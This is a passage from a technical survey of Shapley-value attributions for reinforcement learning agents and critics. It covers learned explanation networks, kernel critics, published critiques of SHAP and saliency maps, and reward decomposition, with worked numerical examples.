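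A network trained on another network's approximations was less accurate than one trained on exact values, as expected when errors carry over from one network to the next. The off-policy value function reached a low error sooner than the on-policy one. Errors were also low in a gridworld with 7 states and, in the game with 15 features, for behaviour and predictions.

Beechey and Şimşek tested scaling on gridworlds with $n$ dimensions and sides of length $l$, which have $n$ features and $l^n$ states. The number of training updates needed to reach a loss of 0.01 grew roughly polynomially with the number of states and barely depended on the number of features. The payoff network needed more updates than the network for the shares, possibly because it has to estimate a value for every subset. They ran all the updates on one workstation with a single graphics card and didn't record computing time,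 so the only evidence on computing requirements is the number of updates.

Exact values are infeasible to compute in larger versions of Mastermind, with four-letter codes drawn from a three-letter alphabet. The table gives the average number of updates over 10 runs, in millions, before each network's loss settled.

| Guesses | Features | States, at least | Behaviour: payoffs / shares | Prediction: payoffs / shares | Outcome: shares |
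|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 43 million | 1.10 / 0.73 | 1.08 / 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 / 0.78 | 1.07 / 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.56 |

The number of states grows by a factor of about 6,500 while the number of updates hardly changes, but this is less impressive than it looks because there are only 81 possible codes. A player that never explores goes through the same sequence of boards every time it faces the same code, so it would meet at most about 400 boards in the largest game. The conditional averages for such a player would be easy to compute exactly, and sampling orders of the features would give a good independent check on the shares.

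There is no entry for the outcome payoffs because that network's loss doesn't settle. Beechey and Şimşek trained it for as many updates as the agent. The final loss of the network for outcome shares rose from 0.16 in the smallest of the three games to 0.63 and then 0.76, while the loss for predictions stayed between 0.16 and 0.18. Returns are spread more widely in the longer games, but this explains only about a 2.5-fold increase. The rest could come from stronger interactions between features or from a worse value function, and we can't tell which from the loss.

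They also show one behaviour explanation from the largest game. The agent has made four guesses, and its next one is CCCB. The three latest guesses have the largest shares, and the first guess and the unused slots have almost none. Beechey and Şimşek call the first guess redundant because the other three establish that the code has one B and three Cs. But those three guesses leave the B in either the third or the fourth position, and the first guess, AACA with one letter in the right place, rules out the third.

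The small share may still be correct. The agent chose its later guesses after seeing that clue, so under conditional removal they can carry the same information. The small share could equally be an error of the networks, and the explanation would look the same. The paper also suggests that the neutral shares of the unused slots indicate that the approximation respects nullity. However, an empty slot reveals how far the game has got, which can change the expected action, so its exact share needn't be zero.

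### Old data and changing policies

Both networks should learn from states in proportion to how often the current policy visits them. If the agent can no longer interact with the environment, the only states available are those in a replay buffer filled by earlier policies. The correct weight for each state would be its frequency under the current policy divided by its frequency in the buffer. Since neither frequency is known, Beechey and Şimşek instead use a ratio of action probabilities, $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)$, where $\pi_t$ is the policy that took the stored action.

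This substitute has a flaw. In any given state, the average of the ratio over the actions that the old policy might have taken is

$$\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}=1$$

provided that the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one does. On average, then, the weights leave the importance of each state unchanged, which is exactly what needed correcting.

The experiments only partly fit this. In the gridworld, the raw weights gave worse results than no weights, as you would expect if they add only noise. But rescaling the weights to sum to 1 within each training batch gave the best results from old data, and the rescaled weights also reduced the error in the small Mastermind game. Rescaling probably helps because it limits the rare, very large weights on old actions, so most of the effective weight falls on recent experience, which resembles the current policy's.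 Clipping the weights to a narrower range reduced accuracy. In Mastermind, fresh data from the final policy was still better than any reweighting.

To explain an agent while it is still learning, Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside it in the small Mastermind game. With one or two gradient updates to the explanation networks per agent update, the error in the prediction shares rose sharply when the agent's return was improving fastest, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low throughout. In the gridworld, the ratio made little difference to the behaviour shares.

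### Doing without the payoff network

The extension said to halve the computation drops the first network. To estimate a subset's payoff when training the second network, the method picks one random state from the agent's experience that matches the known features and uses the critic's output there. This target is noisy, but predicting its mean minimizes the expected squared error, so the best weights stay the same. The noise raises the expected loss by the variance of the sampled outputs, which doesn't depend on the network.

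In the small Mastermind game, the behaviour shares settled before the two-network version had begun to train its second network. Total training time halved, and the result was as accurate as with exact payoffs. The same approach works for predictions. For outcomes, it can replace only the action-probability network, and only in the on-policy version, so it saves little, because most of the training goes into learning the returns.

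The method also has to find matching states, which is as hard as it was for conditional removal with continuous features. With 36 features, even discrete ones, the only match for a large subset may be the explained state itself, so the sampled payoff is just the full estimate. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of the state distribution, which would bring back some of the computation.

### Attributions built into a kernel critic

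Li and colleagues avoid the matching problem by changing the critic. In their algorithm, RSA2C, the value estimate is a weighted sum of similarities to a limited set of stored states $u_j$. Each similarity is a product of one factor per feature:

$$\hat v^\pi(s)=\sum_j \eta_j\prod_{i=1}^{n}k_i(s_i,u_{j,i})$$

To hide a feature, the method averages that feature's factor over experience and leaves the known features' factors unchanged. This average is called a mean embedding. The version with kernel mean embeddings (KME) averages over all the experience, which is marginal removal. The version with conditional mean embeddings (CME) gives more weight to experience that resembles the known features, so it doesn't need exact matches. These labels follow the paper's equations; its abstract swaps them. The kernel width determines how much resemblance counts, and the user must choose it.

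The embeddings make each payoff cheap, but Li and colleagues still write the shares as a sum over all subsets. For a simulated ant robot with 105 features, that is about $4\times10^{31}$ terms. With marginal removal, the product form offers a way out. For one stored state and one state $x$ from experience, write $a_i=k_i(s_i,u_{j,i})$ for the factor of a known feature and $b_i=k_i(x_i,u_{j,i})$ for that of a hidden one. The share of feature $i$ is then

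$$(a_i-b_i)\int_0^1\prod_{l\neq i}\big(\tau a_l+(1-\tau)b_l\big)\,d\tau$$

because Shapley's weight for a subset of size $|C|$ equals $\int_0^1\tau^{|C|}(1-\tau)^{n-|C|-1}d\tau$. By linearity, adding up these terms over stored states and averaging them over experience gives the exact share without listing any subsets. The trick fails for the conditional version, in which the weight of each experienced state depends on the subset. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) cites a paper from May 2026 by Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet on exact shares in linear time for kernels of this product form.

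RSA2C also uses the shares during training, to weight each feature in the policy's measure of how similar two states are. A small minimum weight keeps any feature from dropping out entirely. The formula assumes non-negative importances, so the signs need to be removed first, or a feature that sharply lowered the estimate would count as irrelevant. RSA2C leaves the critic's own similarities unweighted so that the critic doesn't depend on its own explanation.

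They compared the two versions on three simulated control tasks with 10 random seeds each. The returns are followed by their standard deviations.

| Task | Return, marginal (KME) | Return, conditional (CME) | Time to solution, KME | Time to solution, CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −139.8 ± 26.0 | −141.9 ± 26.8 | 610 s | 743 s |
| Two-legged walker | 279.2 ± 6.7 | 275.7 ± 13.4 | 1,265 s | 1,480 s |
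| Ant | 962.0 ± 7.1 | 971.0 ± 15.4 | 508 s | 876 s |

The two versions' returns are too close to show which is better, but the conditional version took 17% to 72% longer. The marginal version concentrated its shares on a few features and the conditional version spread them over more, which Li and colleagues consider a richer explanation. Conditional removal produces some of this spread whenever features duplicate each other, as the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle largely do. Li and colleagues didn't compare either set of shares with exact values, although the pendulum has only three features and therefore eight subsets.

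The attributions helped training on the pendulum, where giving every feature the same weight gave a return of −693. On the ant, equal weights gave 957, almost as good as either version, while soft actor-critic, a standard neural-network algorithm, reached 3,764. Li and colleagues blame the kernel model's limited capacity for that gap. A higher return is only indirect evidence that the attributions are correct, because a weighting can speed up learning without dividing the critic's estimate correctly.

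## Tests and critiques of Shapley attributions

People can draw wrong conclusions from a Shapley value even when it is computed exactly. An engineer who sees a share of +0.46 for "has key" might conclude that the agent needs the key, that the estimate would fall without it, or that the key matters more than the chest. None of these follows from the definition alone. Researchers have tested such conclusions by changing what agents observe and by building small models in which the conclusions do not hold.

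### Blinding robots one feature at a time

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the SHAP package to six simulated control tasks, one with a lunar lander and five with robots that swim, hop or run. The agents observed 8 to 27 numbers and controlled two to eight motors or engines. The researchers explained the agents' actions, so they tested behaviour attributions with marginal removal, not explanations of a critic.

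SHAP fills in the unknown features from a set of past observations called the background data. Engelhardt and colleagues recorded ten episodes per task and reduced them to between 1 and 100 observations, either by random sampling or by clustering, which replaces groups of similar observations with their centres. They compared the shares with those from 1,000 observations. With random sampling, the error shrank roughly with the square root of the number of observations, and clustering usually gave smaller errors. Five observations were enough by the researchers' criterion. The test shows that small background sets can give similar shares to a large one, but not that the shares are correct, because the reference values came from the same method and any distortion from impossible inputs would affect both sets of shares.

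The second experiment compared the shares with the agents' returns. The researchers measured each feature's importance by averaging its absolute shares over 1,000 states and all actions, after scaling each action by its standard deviation. They "blinded" the agent to a feature by replacing it with its average value throughout 100 episodes. If the shares reflected what the agent needs, hiding the features with the largest shares would reduce the return most, and the correlation between importance and remaining return would be close to −1.

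| Task | Features | Return with all features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 279 | −0.83 |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | 4,470 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | 5,967 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.04 |

Five of the six tasks showed the expected relationship, but in the larger ones many low-importance features caused a bigger loss when hidden than high-importance features did. For the hopper, hiding any one feature was almost as disastrous as hiding any other. In videos of the worst failures, robots fell over or reached a position that ended the episode.

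Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that SHAP's difficulty with interactions between features might explain the mismatch. A simpler explanation for part of it is that behaviour shares measure how far a feature moves the action from its average, but even a small error in the action can make a hopping robot fall. The shares could therefore be exactly right about the actions and still be a poor guide to the return, which is why a separate outcome attribution is useful. Engelhardt and colleagues considered using the return as the payoff but left it for future work because of the computation required.

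Blinding is also a narrower test than an outcome attribution. It compares the full set of features with the set that lacks one, whereas a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every subset of the others. This matters in these tasks because hiding several features together often ruined performance even when hiding each one separately had little effect.

To test whether the hopper task requires every feature, the researchers trained new agents, each without one of the features. Most reached returns of around 3,000 or more, and only three features remained hard to do without. The original agent's dependence on the others therefore came from its policy rather than the task.

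Engelhardt and colleagues also warn against misreading how shares change during an episode. In the swimmer, the share of one velocity switched within a few steps from strongly positive to strongly negative, although the feature's role hadn't changed. The switch occurred because the action had changed sign, and the shares have to add up to the action's difference from its average. The same can happen with a critic. In the key example, the share of the chest feature jumps from −0.49 to +0.73 when the agent reaches the chest, because the value rises from just below the baseline to well above it.

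### Moving the bricks

Before Shapley values became common in this field, researchers mostly explained game-playing agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that relied on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

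They then tested some typical claims on two Atari games, using versions that let them change the game state. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a popular claim is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim for it. The map was bright around a tunnel, both for the choice of action and for the predicted reward. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be equally bright. When the researchers moved or mirrored the bricks, the brightness changed with the location, so the map was not evidence that the agent had a general concept of tunnels.

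In Amidar, a game in which the player fills in a grid while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The researchers reset the score, randomised it, fixed it or made it count down. These interventions changed the agents' rewards to different degrees but hardly changed the score's brightness. The researchers also found no meaningful link between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, although watching the game had suggested one.

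None of these maps used Shapley values, so the results aren't direct evidence against them. The faulty step was the inference from "this region affects the output" to "the agent has learned this concept", and people can make the same inference from a Shapley value. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim as a prediction that an experiment could contradict. Changing the game has an advantage over changing the network's input, because it produces a state that can occur in play. The CoinRun experiment changed the game by separating the coin from the end wall.

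### A share doesn't predict the effect of a change

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a single feature. A model computes a score of $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average score is 0. A person with $x=1$ scores 2, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. Raising $x$ further would lower this person's score, which is already at its maximum, even though the above-average $x$ and positive Shapley value might suggest that raising it would help.

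Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They consider attribution methods, such as SHAP, that satisfy completeness (another name for the efficiency axiom) and linearity. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function and data. They prove that, for any moderately rich class of models, such attributions alone cannot guarantee better results than random guessing when inferring how the model responds to changed inputs.

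A small invented example shows why. Three critics observe only whether a vehicle is slow, medium or fast, and each speed is equally common.

| Critic | Slow | Medium | Fast | Baseline | Share of speed at medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 9 | 11 | 8 | +1 |
| Second | 11 | 9 | 4 | 8 | +1 |
| Third | 11 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

The first two critics have the same share at medium speed. Going faster raises the first critic's estimate by 2 and lowers the second's by 5, so a reader can't tell the direction from the share alone. The third critic depends strongly on speed, but speed's share is zero in this state. A feature that the critic ignores always gets zero under marginal removal, but a zero in one state doesn't prove that the critic ignores the feature. The third critic's dependence on speed is visible in the other states, where the shares are +3 and −3.

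The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every user of SHAP does no better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues leave room for guarantees under stronger assumptions about the learning algorithm or the data. If the critic were linear and the features independent, for example, each feature's share would be $\beta_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient, and one could work out the effect of a change from the share. This isn't guaranteed for neural-network critics. The practical way to find the effect of a change is to make it in the input and read the new output, which takes one evaluation of the critic. This works best when the critic saw the changed state in training.

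The result applies directly to prediction attributions with marginal removal. Conditional removal lacks the linearity property when features depend on each other, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives the same shares as marginal removal in the speed example. Outcome attributions aren't covered by the theorem, since their payoffs are the returns of policies that observe only some features instead of the outputs of one fixed model. But they don't support this kind of inference either. In the rain sensor example, rain had an outcome share of zero, although it lowered the return from 8 to 6.

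Bilodeau and colleagues extend their result to the search for spurious features, which a model relies on but shouldn't. An engineer would want an attribution of the CoinRun critic for a similar purpose.

### Duplicate features

Kumar and colleagues also object that the shares depend on which features are listed. Suppose the state in the key example had a third feature, "chest within reach", that always matched "at the chest". The agent, the rewards and the values would stay the same. When the agent is at the chest with the key, conditional removal gives the key +0.23 and the chest +0.73 without the duplicate feature. With it, the key gets +0.16 and the two chest features get +0.41 each, or +0.81 together before rounding. The duplicate's share therefore comes partly from the key and partly from the original chest feature.

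Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of the same model that reach different results because one lists a harmless feature that perfectly matches a sensitive one. Designers of a reinforcement learning agent face the same choice when they decide how to describe the state. The problem affects both prediction and outcome attributions when they use conditional removal. One remedy is to treat the two chest features as one player, which restores the original shares. Under marginal removal, a duplicate that the critic does not use gets no credit and leaves the other shares unchanged, but if the critic used both copies, they would still split the credit.

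Marginal removal has a weakness too, because it evaluates the critic on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the mixed-up inputs that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

Duplicate features also make rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the shares add up. The theorem assumes only that equally good models can use the features differently.

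A faithful ranking puts distance first for one of the two road-sign critics and direction first for the other. If retraining produced the second critic instead of the first, the ranking would flip even though the critic's values on the road hadn't changed. Conditional removal gives both features −0.25 for either critic, so its attributions are stable but don't rank the features. Outcome attributions would have the same problem with two policies that take the same turns but use different parts of the sign.

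### Products and sums

Kumar and colleagues also raise an objection that holds even when all features are independent. Suppose a critic multiplies its features together, and each feature averages zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected product is zero, so only the full set of features has a nonzero payoff, and every feature gets an equal share of it. If the two features are 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5, even though raising the first by 1 would add 0.1 to the estimate and raising the second by 1 would add 10.

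Equal shares are reasonable for a forecaster, who learns nothing from either number alone, but they don't help someone who wants to know which change would have the larger effect. Two features also get equal shares of the outcome, however large or small the features are, if an agent can choose the right action only when it sees both.

Kumar and colleagues trace the difficulty to the linearity axiom, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient" because the sum of two unrelated games often has no clear meaning. In reinforcement learning the sum does have a clear meaning, because a policy's value under step costs and a goal bonus together is the sum of its values under each. This is a good reason to require the shares to add up in the same way.

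### A decisive feature with no credit

Huang and Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with logical explanations. A logical explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees a prediction, whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. It proves that, for functions of any number of yes-or-no variables, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature as more important than a relevant one. An earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), showed that a relevant feature can get a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero one.

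This can happen with a hypothetical robot whose value is 1 when it is docked, whether or not the corridor is blocked. Away from the dock, its value is 4 if the corridor is clear and 0 if it is blocked. All four states are equally common, so the baseline, the average value, is 1.5. The state to explain is the robot docked with the corridor blocked.

| What the forecaster learns first | Forecast at each step | Change from "docked" | Change from "blocked" |
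|---|---|---|---|
| Docked | 1.5, 1, 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Blocked | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Average (the shares) | | 0 | −0.5 |

"Docked" alone guarantees the value of 1, but it gets an attribution of 0 because its two marginal contributions cancel out. The whole −0.5 goes to "blocked", which doesn't change the value when the robot is docked.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that the cause is the use of every coalition. Shapley's original games allow every group of players, but explanations should ignore some sets of features. In the robot example, the problematic payoff is the forecast of someone who knows about the corridor but not the dock.

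The calculation correctly shows why the estimate is 0.5 below average, while the logical explanation identifies which features are enough to guarantee the estimate. The cancellation does show that a feature can have a zero share despite having a large effect in each order. With two features, it would be better to report all four payoffs along with the shares. The logical definition is also hard to apply to a neural-network critic, because almost any change in any input alters the output slightly. Guaranteeing the exact value would then require fixing every feature, so all of them would count as relevant. To avoid this, one would have to decide how much the estimate may vary.

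This criticism applies directly to prediction attributions, and at least part of it applies to outcome attributions. In state 2 of Gridworld-B, knowing $x$ is enough for the agent to go north and collect the full return, so the coordinate $y$ is irrelevant in the logical sense, but its outcome share is −0.17.

### Checking one attribution with another

Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or the internal reasoning behind an agent's choices, and that people who build a story around the values can read too much into them. They recommend treating such a story as a hypothesis and testing it.

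In Beechey and colleagues' Minesweeper example, the unopened squares that hide mines have negative outcome shares. Seeing an unopened square may lower the return because it makes the agent more likely to open that square. To test this hypothesis, they calculated each unopened square's behaviour share for the action of opening it. The shares were positive, which supports the hypothesis, but Beechey and colleagues stress that the outcome shares alone did not guarantee this result.

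A stricter check is possible. In a state that can't recur within an episode, the agent acts once on partial information and then follows its normal policy. Each outcome payoff is therefore the sum of the action probabilities multiplied by the action values. By linearity, the shares combine in the same way:

$$\phi_i^{\text{outcome}}=\sum_a \phi_i^{\text{behaviour}}(a)\;q^\pi(s,a)$$

At the second road sign, turning left is worth 9 and turning right is worth −1, and the direction's behaviour shares for these actions are +0.25 and −0.25. The formula gives $0.25\cdot 9+(-0.25)\cdot(-1)=2.5$, the outcome share found earlier. The formula also applies to Minesweeper, where states never recur because every move opens a square, if the probabilities are rescaled to the available moves before the behaviour shares are calculated. The term for opening the mined square would then show how much of the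 negative share comes from that mistake, and the remaining terms would show the effect on all the other moves. A positive behaviour share alone gives only the sign of one term.

### What people conclude from the numbers

Whether attributions help people is a separate question from whether they are mathematically sound. Kumar and colleagues collected evidence on the first question from ordinary machine learning models. Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used interpretability tools, including the SHAP package. Many misunderstood what the SHAP results represented but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Passi and Jackson described a company meeting in which managers declared a model useful because its list of important features matched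 their intuitions.

Kumar and colleagues also point out that people usually explain an event by contrasting it with a specific alternative. A prediction attribution contrasts the estimate with an average, which may not match anything that can happen. In the road-sign example, the baseline is 8.5, but no junction has that value. The contrast in an outcome attribution is more concrete, because an engineer could run the partly blind agent and watch what it does.

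These studies didn't involve reinforcement learning agents, and in 2025 Beechey and colleagues still listed user studies as future work, along with tools for presenting the attributions and for testing the hypotheses that people form. A useful study of critics could show one group only the value estimate, show a second group the attributions as well, and let a third group change the state and see the new estimate. All three groups would then predict the critic's estimates for states they hadn't seen. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues gives a reason to include the third group, since the attributions might make people more confident without improving their predictions.

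## Which attribution says where the reward came from

An engineer who asks where a value of 9 came from usually wants to know which reward produced it, such as the goal bonus, but a Shapley attribution gives credit only to features. Identifying the reward requires labels on the rewards, and sometimes an experiment that changes the rewards or the world. The calculations and proofs below use Beechey and colleagues' definitions of the prediction and outcome games, and are new except where credited to a named work.

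### Splitting a share by reward channel

A reward channel is one labelled source of reward. The vehicle on the road has two, a step cost of −1 for every move and a bonus of +10 for reaching the goal. Write $v_c$ for the expected return from channel $c$ alone, so that $v^\pi=\sum_c v_c$. Averaging over the matching states keeps this sum intact:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v^\pi(S)\mid S_C=s_C\big]=\sum_c\mathbb{E}\big[v_c(S)\mid S_C=s_C\big]$$

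Every payoff in the prediction game is thus a sum of channel payoffs. Shapley values are linear, so a feature's share of the value is the sum of its shares in the channels. The outcome game splits in the same way, because the return of a partly blind policy is the sum of what it collects in each channel. All the channels must use the same policy and the same steady-state distribution. (Beechey and colleagues state their linearity axioms for combinations of two policies, whereas here one policy collects two kinds of reward.)

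At the second junction, where the sign shows (Left, 2 miles), each feature had a prediction share of +0.25. The channels divide each share as follows.

| Channel | Value at (Right, 10 miles) | Value at (Left, 2 miles) | Baseline | Each feature's prediction share at (Left, 2 miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.25 |
| Goal bonus | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | +0.25 |

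The whole share comes from the step cost, because the bonus is worth the same at both junctions and cancels. The second junction has a higher value only because one move remains instead of two.

Each feature's outcome share at the same junction was 2.5, and it splits the other way.

| Channel | Return after turning left | Return after turning right | Return if the vehicle guesses | Each feature's outcome share |
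|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Goal bonus | 10 | 0 | 5 | +2.5 |
| Both | 9 | −1 | 4 | +2.5 |

Either turn costs 1 point, but turning right forfeits the 10-point goal bonus. Prediction attributions compare the states that the agent visits, so they reflect the step cost, which differs between the junctions. The bonus is the same at each junction, so it affects only outcome attributions, which compare the actions available in one state. The sign's prediction attribution of +0.25 therefore comes from the step cost, not the goal bonus.

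In a state that can't recur, a feature's outcome share was the sum over actions of its behaviour share times the action value. The same formula gives the outcome share for each reward channel when we use only that channel's action values. The direction's behaviour shares were +0.25 for left and −0.25 for right, so its outcome share is $0.25\cdot(-1)-0.25\cdot(-1)=0$ from the step cost and $0.25\cdot 10-0.25\cdot 0=2.5$ from the bonus.

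The prediction shares separate cleanly only when there is no discounting. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bonus is worth 9 at the first junction and 10 at the second. Each feature's share at the second junction then contains +0.25 from the bonus and +0.225 from the step cost.

One can also split a value by time instead of by source. The vehicle receives −1 and then 9 if it starts at the first junction, and 9 and then 0 if it starts at the second. Without discounting, each feature at the second junction gets +2.5 for the next reward and −2.25 for the one after it, which again add up to +0.25. The bonus got no credit in the split by source because the vehicle collects it from either junction. In the split by time, the bonus gives each feature two large shares that almost cancel, because it arrives one step earlier from the second junction.

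### What a single critic leaves out

A critic's outputs of 8 and 9 don't determine this split. Another vehicle on the same route could have no step cost, a goal bonus of 9 and a discount factor of 8/9. Its values would also be 8 and 9, so its prediction shares would be the same, but all of its value would come from the bonus. The two critics are identical, so no analysis of their outputs can distinguish the two cases.

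The remedy is to learn a separate action-value function for each type of reward. Agents usually receive their rewards as a lump sum. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of an agent for the video game Dota 2, whose reward combines more than ten types, including kills, deaths and net worth. They gave the agent a list of rewards instead and learned one function per type. These functions add up to the ordinary action value, and one action's advantage over another can be charted with one bar per type.

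That method compares actions and leaves out the features. Beechey and colleagues mention it as a separate line of work that depends on an assumption about the structure of the reward, which their own framework doesn't need. They are right, but the reward labels also make it possible to answer questions about rewards, so the two methods work well together. Dividing a channel's value into Shapley shares shows which features contribute to the forecast of that reward.

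The channel estimates must all describe the same policy. The Hybrid Reward Architecture, an earlier method designed to speed up learning, doesn't meet this requirement because it trains each channel as if the agent would go on to pursue that reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where reaching the treasure ends the episode. In the cell directly below the treasure, the agent drove into a wall until time ran out. The gold channel's estimate for this action included the reward for fetching the gold afterward, and the treasure channel's estimate included the reward for fetching the treasure. The estimates therefore added up to more for bumping into the wall than for taking the treasure.

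A Shapley value computed from such channels would divide returns that no single policy obtains. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by finding the action with the highest total over all channels and updating every channel as if the agent will take that action. They prove that each channel converges to its correct value under the best overall policy when the estimates are stored in a table. A neural-network version came close to the exact channel values in the small grid, while the Hybrid Reward Architecture stayed far from them.

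*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine reward decomposition with other explanation methods. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) studies one such combination and reports that the Hybrid Reward Architecture learned about as well as an ordinary agent in a highway-driving task. This result doesn't show whether the channel values are right, because an agent can drive well on a sum whose parts are wrong.

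*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) applies reward decomposition to actor-critic algorithms. The critic has one output for each reward component, trained on that component alone, and the actor learns to maximize the weighted sum of the outputs. A simple version performed clearly worse than the original soft actor-critic algorithm across eight control tasks.

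Two changes closed the performance gap. Soft actor-critic keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate, and the researchers found that all the components should come from the critic with the lower total. They also used an optimiser that handles conflicts between the components' gradients. The modified algorithm slightly outperformed the original on average, so keeping the channels separate need not reduce performance.

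MacGlashan and colleagues also measure how much each component affects the agent's choice of action. In one of their examples, a component has a large value that is nearly the same for every action, so it hardly influences the choice. Similarly, the goal bonus in the prediction game is large in both states and gets no credit.

Towers and colleagues built a network that outputs the expected reward at each future step. When they trained it only on the sum of these predictions, the individual predictions did not converge to the right rewards, so they had to train each one against its own target. They started from Atari agents trained by other researchers, and the retrained agents scored close to the originals.

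They then used saliency maps to find which parts of the image mattered for near and distant rewards. Shapley values would suit this purpose because each feature's shares of the entries would add up exactly to its share of the whole value. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) learn expected outcomes step by step for the chosen action and its alternatives, and report that this makes the composition of the reward easier to understand.

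For a trained agent with a single critic, an engineer can keep the policy fixed, run it with rewards labelled by channel, and average each channel's returns. This correctly splits the policy's true values, but not the old critic's estimates, which may differ from them.

### When a reward disappears

Suppose someone removes the goal bonus after training but leaves the vehicle's policy and critic unchanged. The vehicle drives as before, so the steady-state distribution stays the same, but reaching the goal now yields only the step cost.

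| | (Right, 10 miles) | (Left, 2 miles) | Baseline | Each feature's prediction share at (Left, 2 miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | +0.25 |
| True value | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.25 |
| Critic's error | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The critic is 10 points too high at both junctions, but its shares are still correct for the true value because the whole error is in the baseline, which the attribution subtracts before dividing anything. The outcome shares, by contrast, fall from 2.5 to 0 if the engineer recomputes them from new trips, because both turns at the second junction now return −1.

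This follows from linearity. Let $e=\hat v^\pi-v^\pi$ be the critic's error in each state. Each payoff in the critic's game minus the matching payoff in the true value's game is an average of $e$ over the matching states, so

$$\phi_i(\hat v^\pi)-\phi_i(v^\pi)=\phi_i(e),\qquad \sum_i\phi_i(e)=e(s)-\mathbb{E}[e(S)]$$

A critic's shares differ from the true shares by the Shapley attribution of the critic's error. By efficiency, the error's shares add up to the error in the state being explained minus the average error. A critic whose error is the same in every state has correct shares.

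Errors that vary between states do affect the shares. In the example of the emptied chest, the true values are zero in all three states, but the critic outputs 8.1, 9 and 10. Its entire output is error, so the shares of +0.23 for the key and +0.73 for the chest come entirely from error. The missing reward is 10 points in both examples, but here discounting makes the lost chest count differently in each state. Without discounting, the critic would output 10 everywhere and every share would be zero.

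Combining the two results gives a full account of a critic's share, with one term for each reward that the environment still pays and one for the error:

$$\phi_i(\hat v^\pi)=\sum_c\phi_i(v_c)+\phi_i(e)$$

An engineer can estimate the last term without knowing the true value function. The expected return from a state is its true value, so averaging the critic's output minus the observed return, over all visits that match the known features, gives the payoff of the error game:

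$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(S)\mid S_C=s_C\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat v^\pi(S_t)-G_t\mid S_{t,C}=s_C\big]$$

When no feature is known, this is the average gap between forecast and return, which is 10 for the vehicle without a bonus. An engineer should check this gap before looking at the shares. If instead the critic had wrongly valued the second junction at 20 with the bonus still in place, the error would be 0 at the first junction and 11 at the second. Each feature's share there would be +3, of which +2.75 would be error. Returns vary between episodes in most environments, so the estimate needs many visits to each group of matching states.

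The outcome attribution is only as up to date as the returns used to calculate it. If the engineer calculates it from stored action values or from a network trained on old experience, the direction and distance still get 2.5 each. A share of 0 from new trips doesn't prove that a reward has gone, because the share is also 0 at the first junction, where the bonus was in place all along and either turn was good enough.

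Channel critics trained alongside the agent can show which rewards the value was learned from, which new trips can't. After the bonus is gone, its channel critic would still output 10 at both junctions, while labelled rewards from new trips would give 0 for that channel. Comparing the two identifies the bonus as the source of the error. Because MacGlashan and colleagues keep each component's weight outside its estimate, an engineer could also set the bonus's weight to zero and get −2 and −1 for the unchanged policy without any training.

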